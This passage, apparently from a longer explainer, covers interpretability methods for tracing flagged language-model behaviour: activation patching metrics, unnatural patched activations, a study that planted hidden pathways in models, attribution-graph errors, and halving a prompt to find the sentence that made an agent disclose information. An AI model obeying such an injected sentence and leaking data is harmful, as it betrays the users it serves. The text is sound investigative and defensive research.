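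*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of altering the prompt can lead to different conclusions. For instance, suppose a patch raises the log-odds of refusing from −6 to −2, and the value in the normal run is 6. The recovery is 33% in log-odds. The probability of refusing rises from 0.2% to 12%, compared with 99.8% in the normal run, which is a recovery of only 12%. An operator with a 20% cutoff would therefore keep this component if they measured recovery in log-odds but discard it if they used probability.

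### Activations the model would never produce

Replacing one unit's reading without changing those of the units correlated with it breaks the correlations between them. Suppose two units with a correlation of 0.9 have readings of (2, 2) in the normal run and (−2, −2) in the flagged run. Patching only the first unit's normal reading into the flagged run gives (2, −2), the extremely rare pair from the earlier Mahalanobis distance example. The model's response to that pair may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

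Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching individual coordinates often enough makes unnatural activations almost unavoidable. If the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Only rectangular boxes lined up with the axes avoid this problem. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common kinds of intervention.

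An unnatural state can be harmless. If later layers use only the sum of two units, changing their values from (1, 1) to (2, 0) does not affect the output. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text. The patch may then restore the right answer through that pathway, and the operator would blame a component that did not contribute to the flagged behaviour.

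Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. They tried about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are".

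To detect interventions that worked for the wrong reason, Liu and Chen reran each one while forcing later neurons to stay within the ranges they have on normal prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on unusual activity. This check had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. Measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones was less reliable. Two such measures had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, so the interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to look more natural than the others.

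When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A monitor of single units has the same weakness. Liu and Chen therefore also compared the neurons' joint activity with the most similar natural examples. The AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 on two of the models and on one of the third model's two tasks, but stayed at 0.48 on the other task.

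The risk was greatest when the researchers used an optimiser to find a direction that would change the answer. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes came mainly from planted pathways that visibly affected individual neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The problem may therefore be rare in practice, although this check would miss unusual combinations. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search that excluded the model's main directions. An operator can reduce the risk by copying complete residual-stream vectors from a real run before trying optimised directions.

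### Errors in attribution graphs

Rerunning a model for every component takes time, so researchers often use an *attribution graph* instead. The graph estimates the effects of many interventions at once from derivatives, which measure how much each feature in one layer responds to a tiny change in a feature of an earlier layer. Real interventions are larger, so the estimate can fail when features switch on or off.

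Suppose a feature extractor keeps only the two features with the highest scores, 5 and 3, and sets a third feature, with a score of 2.9, to zero. An intervention then raises the third feature's score to 3.1. Its activation rises from 0 to 3.1, and the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 0. A graph that assumes the selection stays the same predicts no change in either.

Li (2026), who was not involved in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured this error in small language models in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In Pythia-70M, the usual graph had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Updating the selection using the predicted change in scores reduced the error to 0.121.

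However, the improved graph was worse at predicting the model's output. On a test of choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features describe only part of the model's activity, and changes in the rest cancel much of the effect of features switching on and off. A graph can therefore correctly identify which features change but misjudge how much those changes affect the output.

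Exact recomputation was also faster at this scale, taking 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions on one graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the improved graph. Once correlations or a graph have reduced the candidates to a few dozen, the operator may as well rerun the model.

### Causes outside the network

Even perfect patching would explain only how the network turned the suspicious sentence into a disclosure. The weights were frozen, so the change on Tuesday afternoon began with the sentence. Often the quickest way to find such a sentence is to edit the prompt rather than the units. If one of 64 sentences is responsible, the operator can find it in six rounds by replacing half of them with harmless ones, checking whether the behaviour stops, and repeating with the half that contains it. This search fails if either of two sentences can produce the behaviour alone, or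 if both are needed, for the same reasons that patching a single head can fail. An agent may have read the sentence on a web page it opened many steps earlier.

The sentence works only because training made the model respond to it that way. Deleting it from one prompt stops one attack, but fixing the underlying weakness may require further training. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to find out when H-Neurons first appear. They applied classifiers trained on the finished chat models to earlier versions of those models, from before developers trained them to follow instructions. The classifiers still predicted false answers well above chance, and the H-Neurons' weights had changed less than most during the later training.

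Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons originate in pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They suggest that this stage rewards fluent guesses whether or not they are true. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it by training a model with a different objective. The evidence also doesn't identify any particular training texts. To show that a set of texts was responsible, researchers would have to retrain the model without them, intervening on the training data instead of on a unit.
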